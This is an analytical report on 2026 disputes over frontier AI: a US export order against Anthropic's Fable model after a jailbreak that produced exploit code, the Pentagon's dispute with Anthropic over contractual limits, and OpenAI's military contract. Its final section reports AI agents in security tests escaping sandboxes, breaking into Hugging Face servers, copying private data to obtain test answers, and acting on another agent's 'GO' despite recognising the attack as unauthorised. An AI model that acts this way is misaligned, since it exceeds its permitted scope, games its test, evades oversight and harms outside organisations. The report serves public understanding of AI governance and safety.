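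*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account of the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when it refused.

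Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

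Fable's classifiers were deliberately broad and blocked some safe answers, so a minor jailbreak might unlock only those. Anthropic maintains that the Amazon technique unlocked nothing more. The R Street Institute quoted a security researcher who had read the findings and likewise thought they showed ordinary defensive questions.

Anthropic has the better evidence so far, because it named the models and others can repeat the comparison, while the government has published no technical findings. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly needed the order lifted. The outcome fits both accounts. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, which is roughly the fix Sacks says officials had wanted from the start. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

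The fix may not have been the only reason for lifting the order. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is hardly a technical criterion. The order may also have had another motive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He cautions that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

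### Sorting users by nationality

The order could work as written only if Anthropic could tell foreign nationals from Americans. Anthropic's account system could distinguish paying customers from non-paying ones and approved partners from the public, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching off the models for everyone, including the Americans still allowed to use them.

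The order was a procedural rule, and the government did not hold a key to the models. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could shut the models off on its own servers.

The simplest way to restrict access more selectively would have been to check each user's network address, which usually gives a rough location. But location is a poor guide to nationality. Suppose a service has 10 million users in the United States, of whom 5% are foreign nationals, and 30 million abroad, of whom 1% are Americans (these figures are invented). Even if the check placed every user in the right country, it would admit 500,000 foreign nationals and shut out 300,000 Americans. People abroad can also connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. If 2% of the users abroad connected through a VPN server in the United States, the check would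 admit another 600,000 people, nearly all of them foreign nationals.

Documents would give better evidence. The regulations treat citizens and lawful permanent residents as American for this purpose, so a user would have to show something like a passport or a residence card. An ordinary photo ID often proves identity but not nationality. The company would also have to make sure the document belonged to the person using the account, perhaps with a live selfie at sign-up and occasional checks later.

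This is a large job but a possible one. If 10 million people submitted documents and software settled 95% of the cases, staff would have to review the other 500,000. At five minutes each, that comes to about 42,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 260 people. Anthropic could probably have built such a system in a few months, but not on a Friday evening.

Business customers are harder to sort because the account usually belongs to the firm. An American bank may have foreign nationals among its staff and contractors, and all their requests may come through one internal tool with a single digital key. Anthropic would have to rely on the bank to check its own people. Automated agents complicate this further, since one agent may work overnight for a team of several nationalities. The regulations also count companies incorporated outside the United States as foreign, so an American working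 for a Toronto firm might qualify even though her employer did not.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and many smaller companies build products on them, so Anthropic may be two or three businesses away from the person typing. Each business in the chain would have to pass on reliable information about its users, and a mistake by any of them could give a foreign national access. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections, including software that automatically switches to the newest model or sends requests to a suspended one through another supplier.

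Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided most of these problems. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic already controlled access to Mythos 5 by organisation, so it could apply this list almost immediately. The government had replaced its original distinction with one that the software could enforce.

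A list suits a restricted model with few partners, but it would not have helped the hundreds of millions of people who Anthropic said had access to Fable 5.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Export rules normally require public consultation, but the Commerce Department can skip it by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

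These rules fit a model's weights fairly well, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that a control on weights would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, since the weights never leave the company's servers. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

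The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. That could justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, and that would again depend on the disputed jailbreak.

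The department's boldest claim would be that using the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

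The best counterargument is that if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers (distillation), access starts to resemble a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A programmer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. The analogy is good, though distillation may need less skill and can be done on a much larger scale.

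More basically, the order did not fit one of the provisions the letter cited, which covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. The order applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any such use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the point.

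Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. He mainly objected to a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personal quarrels. With a standard, a developer would know in advance how dangerous a model or jailbreak must be before the government can act, who decides, and how to get an order lifted. Without one, a company can't know whether it is complying until a letter arrives, and the public can't tell a justified order from a vindictive one. Suspicion that this order was vindictive was understandable, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over a separate dispute.

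Emergency power can still be justified, because a dangerous flaw can appear overnight, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It proposes requiring public disclosure and court review, and possibly allowing Congress to override the decision.

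### Earlier controls on software

Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that export controls on software and data have "fared far worse" than those on physical goods. The best-known failure involved Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a weapon. During that time he published the source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan. The investigators closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

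The Fable order failed because the model ran on servers that one company controlled, so the order stopped everyone, including people it was supposed to leave alone. The controls on encryption had stopped too few people, because nobody could recall the copies of PGP. Hosting a model solves that enforcement problem, at least until somebody leaks the weights, distils the model or releases an equally capable one.

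That last possibility limits what such an order can achieve. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls and would do better to regulate it at home. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, an attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7 that evening. An order aimed at skills that only Mythos 5 had would have made more sense, but Anthropic had already limited that model to selected partners.

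RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that the episode showed users in allied countries that they could lose a frontier model overnight, which may push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

### Steps between inaction and shutdown

Rasser proposes matching the response to the seriousness of the problem:

| What reviewers find | What the government does |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Requires a patch and monitoring |
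| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Allows release on conditions, with narrower access and fuller logs |
| A high-risk skill with safeguards that users can bypass | Restricts access temporarily and requires fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Issues an emergency order and begins a classified review |

This would have given officials more choices in June, but they would still have had to decide which row applied. Anthropic would have picked the first, and Sacks one of the last two. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create an independent agency to make that decision, building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. The agency would have 72 hours to review a credible and urgent claim before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish a written decision. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

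Three days is very little time to evaluate a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking only one claim about a model it had already studied, because developers would have to submit models for a 30-day review before release. This is reasonable, but CAISI is small for the job, with about 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024.

The 72-hour review also has a drawback that Rasser does not discuss. If the model stays available during the review and the claim turns out to be true, attackers have three more days to use it. If the government suspends the model first, a false claim could shut it down for three days. A competitor could exploit that, and a competitor's report led to the June order.

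A partial restriction could reduce both drawbacks. Fable already passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have sent every cybersecurity request there for a few days and left the rest of Fable running. This would have separated requests by subject, which classifiers can detect reasonably well, and avoided the question of nationality. It would have annoyed programmers and would not have stopped anyone who could disguise a security question as something else.

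Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily others could find it. The June technique would presumably score low on added ability, since other models could do the same things. It might score high on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic did not explain in the proposal how to combine the four scores, and the method would heavily affect the overall rating in a case like this.

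### The unpublished framework for covered models

The executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

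The administration finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report relaying Axios. An official told Axios that the White House might not publish even the unclassified parts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. OpenAI has said it submitted GPT-6 Astra.

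The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the wider launch waited until the administration approved it in July. A company can still legally refuse such a request. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause its release. Other developers saw that the shutdown order came after this request failed.

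There is a case for some secrecy, because published test questions would help developers train a model to pass, and details of the government's cyber testing could help its adversaries. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a similar argument, though it concedes that nobody would accept secret rules for approving medicines. The argument does not justify keeping the terms of participation secret, such as how the government picks trusted partners or what happens when a model does badly. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under a published law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules, since the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

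The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it withheld a further 30 records in full. These include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that links to the government's index. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal documents. The framework was still secret in early November.

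The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

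## The Pentagon dispute over contract limits on military use

Earlier in 2026, before the government restricted a company's model with the June order, Anthropic had tried to restrict the Pentagon's use of Claude through contract terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected both limits, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and moved its classified work to other companies. OpenAI signed an agreement that it said protected similar limits, partly by controlling where its models run.

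### What each side wanted

Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 Anthropic signed one of four Pentagon contracts for AI prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. The others went to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic's two limits left most military work open. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company allowed. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on television in November that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms,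 which would presumably bind a defence contractor without a special agreement.

In a statement quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. Because he objected to the models' unreliability and not to autonomous weapons in principle, his objection could lapse as the models improve.

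The surveillance limit mattered because of a gap in the law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that American authorities can legally buy people's data from brokers. Different brokers might sell location histories and shopping records, and an AI model could combine them for millions of people far more cheaply than human analysts could. Each step might be legal, but the result would be hard to distinguish from mass surveillance.

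The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they mainly disagreed about who would decide the unclear cases. The government's own lawyers would decide them under an "all lawful purposes" term, while Anthropic's terms would give the company a say.

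Officials also doubted they could depend on Claude. Anthropic had raised concerns about the model's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Defence officials then asked whether Claude would work as expected during an operation. Lemnitzer had expressed much the same worry about coded locks in 1962.

### From the January memo to the designation

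In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on a later court opinion, that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks.

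Hegseth followed with an official determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in work for the department.

Replacing Claude took months after the ban. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

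### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. That case involved Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that openly enforcing a contract restriction did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. She called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

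The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

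The court treated a trained refusal, which is a technical barrier for the user, as the manipulation. Oddly, a company would therefore seem to be safer under this law if it wrote the same limit only into its contract and trained its model to do whatever the customer asked. The ruling could encourage suppliers to rely on rules instead of barriers. This effect may be weaker in practice, because the judges also relied on other evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) mentions that Claude had reportedly refused government tasks in the past, though Anthropic later resolved these problems.

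The majority had also worried about AI's unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. Amodei had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep frontier models out of autonomous weapons.

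On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, claiming that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

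The petition was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's ban remained in force. The September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named three red lines, two of which match Anthropic's. The third covers high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Some of the contract terms behind these red lines are much stronger than others.

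| Term | Kind of limit | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Permission | Nothing |
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Restates law and policy | Very little |
| It will not make high-stakes decisions that law or policy reserves for a human | Restates law and policy | Very little |
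| Autonomous systems must pass tests before deployment | Restates policy | Names the January 2023 version of the policy |
| Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment and surveillance laws | Restates law | Very little |
| Domestic police work only where the law allows it | Restates law | Very little |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data (added 2 March) | Promise | Rules out some lawful uses |
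| No use by agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement | Promise | Excludes some lawful users |
| Cloud deployment only, with no models on edge devices | Architecture | Keeps the model out of the weapon |
| OpenAI runs and updates the filters | Architecture | Can block a request |
| Cleared OpenAI staff work alongside the military | Human oversight | A chance to notice misuse |

The autonomous weapons clause depends on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. The department decides what is appropriate. If it decided that a particular weapon needed no human approval for each strike, the clause would not stop OpenAI's model from directing that weapon.

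Clauses that restate the law still have some value, because they make an illegal use a breach of contract too. OpenAI could then end the agreement without having to persuade a court that the government had broken a surveillance law. But it would have to discover the breach first, and termination is the only remedy it mentions.

OpenAI also claims that the contract ties the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if the government later weakens them. The published text gives only limited support for this. It gives an exact date for only one policy, Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to cases where law, regulation or policy "requires human control", which an ordinary reader would take to mean whatever the rules require at any given time. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

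The surveillance clause of 2 March is the strongest of the written promises. It forbids deliberately tracking Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which addresses the gap that Jain described. But it covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not apply when analysts looking for foreigners also collect data on Americans. The Pentagon could also argue that location records without names are not identifiable, though someone's nightly location usually reveals where they live.

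The contract language OpenAI released does not include the exclusion of the NSA. The company reports only that the department "affirmed" it. Rozenshtein, the law professor who criticised the June order, told The Intercept (2026) that the exclusion belonged in the contract, not in a tweet. He thought either OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" or the two sides understood the contract differently. The second possibility may be more dangerous because the disagreement would probably surface during an urgent operation.

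Accounts of OpenAI's filters already conflict. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over them. The Verge's source, whom Transformer quotes, claims that OpenAI's classifiers could not block an action that the government had judged legal. The published text does not show which account is right. If a filter blocked a lawful request, OpenAI could cite its discretion, and the Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes.

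### What cloud-only deployment excludes

An edge device, such as a drone with an onboard processor, does its own computing instead of relying on a data centre. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an edge device, and that a cloud-only agreement therefore prevents its models from powering one.

The argument is sound for the last part of an attack. Suppose a drone is chasing a truck that moves at 15 metres a second. If the drone has to send a picture to a data centre and wait two seconds for instructions, the truck will have moved 30 metres. An enemy can also jam the connection, which would leave the drone without guidance. A weapon that has to recognise and follow a moving target without a reliable link therefore needs some kind of model on board.

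That model does not have to be large. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that recognise targets with a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A frontier model would not fit on such a drone. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of 13 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together can draw about 9 kilowatts, far more than a small drone can supply. For small drones, the ban on edge devices therefore mostly rules out something already impractical. It matters more for ships and large aircraft, which could carry a rack of servers, and it will matter more for drones if capable models keep shrinking.

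A remote model could still make the decisions that come before the final chase. The Bumblebee, another drone used in Ukraine, completes an attack by itself once a human has picked the target. A model in a data centre could pick the targets instead. It could search hours of surveillance video for vehicles that look like missile launchers, rank them, assign a drone to each and send the coordinates to the drones, whose own small models would complete the attacks.

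This needs very little communication. A target's position and a short description fit in about 1,000 bits. Even a poor link carrying 1,000 bits a second could send them in one second, so a drone could be out of contact for more than 99.9% of a 20-minute flight. If the target is a building, the data centre can send the coordinates before take-off, so jamming the link afterwards would not prevent the strike.

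Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and edge, according to a report in The Atlantic that Transformer cites. Its reason was roughly that military networks increasingly connect drones to data centres, and commanders want those connections to be as good as possible. The report described the boundary as "less a wall and more of a gradient".

OpenAI's barrier keeps the model's weights off machines that an enemy might capture, and it prevents a weapon that has lost contact from using the model to choose a new target. It also denies the Pentagon a copy that it could retrain to remove the refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But only the contract and the filters restrict the model's use in target selection and strike planning. The barrier does not limit surveillance, because combining huge databases is ordinary work for a data centre.

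The filters cannot fully close the gap either. A classifier can detect that a request is about ranking targets, but according to The Verge's source, it cannot confirm that a person reviewed the model's choice before the strike, because that review happens later and in other software.

Even a record of human approval may not show how carefully a person checked each decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 300 targets a day. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each can approve them all in 100 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50 hours, the work of about six officers on eight-hour shifts. The log would show 300 human approvals in either case, and would show the difference only if it also recorded how long each one took.

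### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Providers can monitor ordinary accounts much more easily than use on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet. Only staff with security clearances can look at the classified traffic, and they may not be allowed to describe what they see to colleagues who lack clearance, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

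The military used Claude on classified networks through a software platform and cloud service operated by Palantir and Amazon, not Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). During the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government customers, after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. This suggests that Anthropic's technical control consisted mostly of refusals it had trained into Claude beforehand, and that it could not switch the model off during an operation.

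OpenAI promises more, saying its cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, with help from cleared engineers and safety researchers. Its published account does not specify which requests those people can see, how long the logs last or whom they may tell about a violation. These details determine whether the company could detect a breach.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four of the 2025 agreements included a clause on two-way information sharing. The companies also had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to an extract in the AI Now Institute's piece of the same title. These duties bring engineers and officers into regular contact, but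 a supplier cannot learn what a unit recently asked its model to do from a forecast of what might go wrong with future models.

One released document describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon now says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

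OpenAI's denial may well be true, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. The 27 February contract update, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. A low refusal rate would mean that trained refusals stopped fewer requests, leaving more for the filters and staff to catch. It would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had removed every safeguard, since it also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less for approved security workers.

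Even if OpenAI could read every request, it would still lack some of the facts its red lines depend on. A request to find connections among 10,000 phone records may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, especially if numbers have replaced the names. An auditor with access to the military's other systems could check whose phones they are much better than a supplier could. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI engineer, also argues for independent assessment, but because companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

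### Whether a supplier should hold a veto

The main objection to Anthropic's position is that the head of an AI company is not elected, unlike the president and Congress. In April, after the appeals court refused to suspend the ban, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Some critics of the military share part of this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations had gained power over decisions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

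The reply is that a supplier who declines to sell something has not vetoed it, because the government can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did so, signing an agreement with OpenAI within hours and later reaching others with companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

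The strength of this reply depends on how quickly the government can switch suppliers. In February the Pentagon relied on one frontier model for classified work, and replacing it took more than six months. A refusal during that time could have left a unit without a substitute, which is close to a veto. If several suppliers were already approved, the same refusal would be an inconvenience, but if they all adopted the same limits, the government would again have no alternative.

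When the military learns about a limit also matters. Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly, so commanders could plan around them as they do around an aircraft's range. Trained refusals are less predictable. A model taught to refuse one kind of task sometimes refuses a permitted task that resembles it, as security researchers found with the cyber safeguards. Thayer's stronger point is that this uncertainty is hard to accept when an operation depends on the system. A contract term cannot interrupt a mission by mistake, but it cannot deliberately stop one either.

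The government could have let the contract end and bought other models without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon's answer is that its contractors also use Claude, so ending its own contract would not have removed the model from the supply chain. That could justify barring Claude from defence work, but not what the government first tried, which by Lin's account was to ban defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

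Congress could answer the democratic objection by setting the limits itself. The annual defence bill could, for example, require human approval for each strike or bar the military from buying Americans' data for analysis by AI. Such limits would come from elected lawmakers and apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing companies. Companies would also not have to choose between their principles and a large customer.

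A statute would still be a procedural rule, and the executive would apply it on networks that outsiders cannot see. Holifield's subcommittee had to visit the bases to learn how little the law on American warheads in Europe achieved. A law on military AI would need similar checks, such as logs of who approved each strike and inspectors cleared to read them. A coded lock could go further by keeping a weapon from firing until an officer entered an approval, but only if that officer did not answer to the commander who wanted to skip the review.

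## Written limits and network isolation in tests of AI agents

The Pentagon dispute was about what people may do with a model, but when a model works as an agent, its developer also has to restrict what the model does. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in their security tests had broken into other organisations' computers. In September another OpenAI agent reached the internet during training.

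### Instructions and closed networks

A developer testing whether an agent can break into a practice server can write in the task that this server is the only permitted target. The agent then has to interpret the limit correctly and keep to it for hours, even if the server can't be broken into. The developer can also put the agent and the server on a network with no connection to anything else, so that an agent that misreads or ignores its instructions has no other target to attack.

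Written instructions can also conflict. OpenAI told one research model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. A sandbox should have stopped it, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness and got around it.

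Complete isolation is often impractical because agents need to install software. OpenAI's sandboxes could therefore contact an internal service that downloaded approved software packages from the internet. Only the service had a direct connection, so the isolation depended on the service's security. According to the blogger Dubach, the service became a path to the internet.

Developers also switch off other safeguards in these tests, because they can learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try. Preventing harm then depends more on the sandbox than it would in a commercial product.

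### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to attack only the software in their task, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. An internal research model, never meant for release, was responsible for most of the incident, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

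The agents looked for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, might have them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. Agents separately gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

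Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the attack the next day. During its investigation, Hugging Face had found that the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish people responding to an attack from attackers, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

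The barrier was too weak, but OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the test much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the package service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

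### What the written limit achieved

Some agents recognised the limit. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on to get the solution. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on their improvised message board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. These agents had no equivalent of the sealed codes a missile crew uses to check an order. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

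Other agents refused to take part, and a few even destroyed material to stop the transfer of private data. This resistance helped less than it would in a missile silo, where an unauthorised launch normally needs at least four willing officers. Here one willing agent could be enough, so adding agents to a test makes a breach more likely. If each of 300 agents independently had a 1% chance of ignoring the limit, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

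Better instructions can still reduce the risk considerably. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would lower each agent's chance to 0.01% and the group's to about 3%. The experiments were preliminary and changed both the software and the instructions, so the instructions may account for only part of the reduction.

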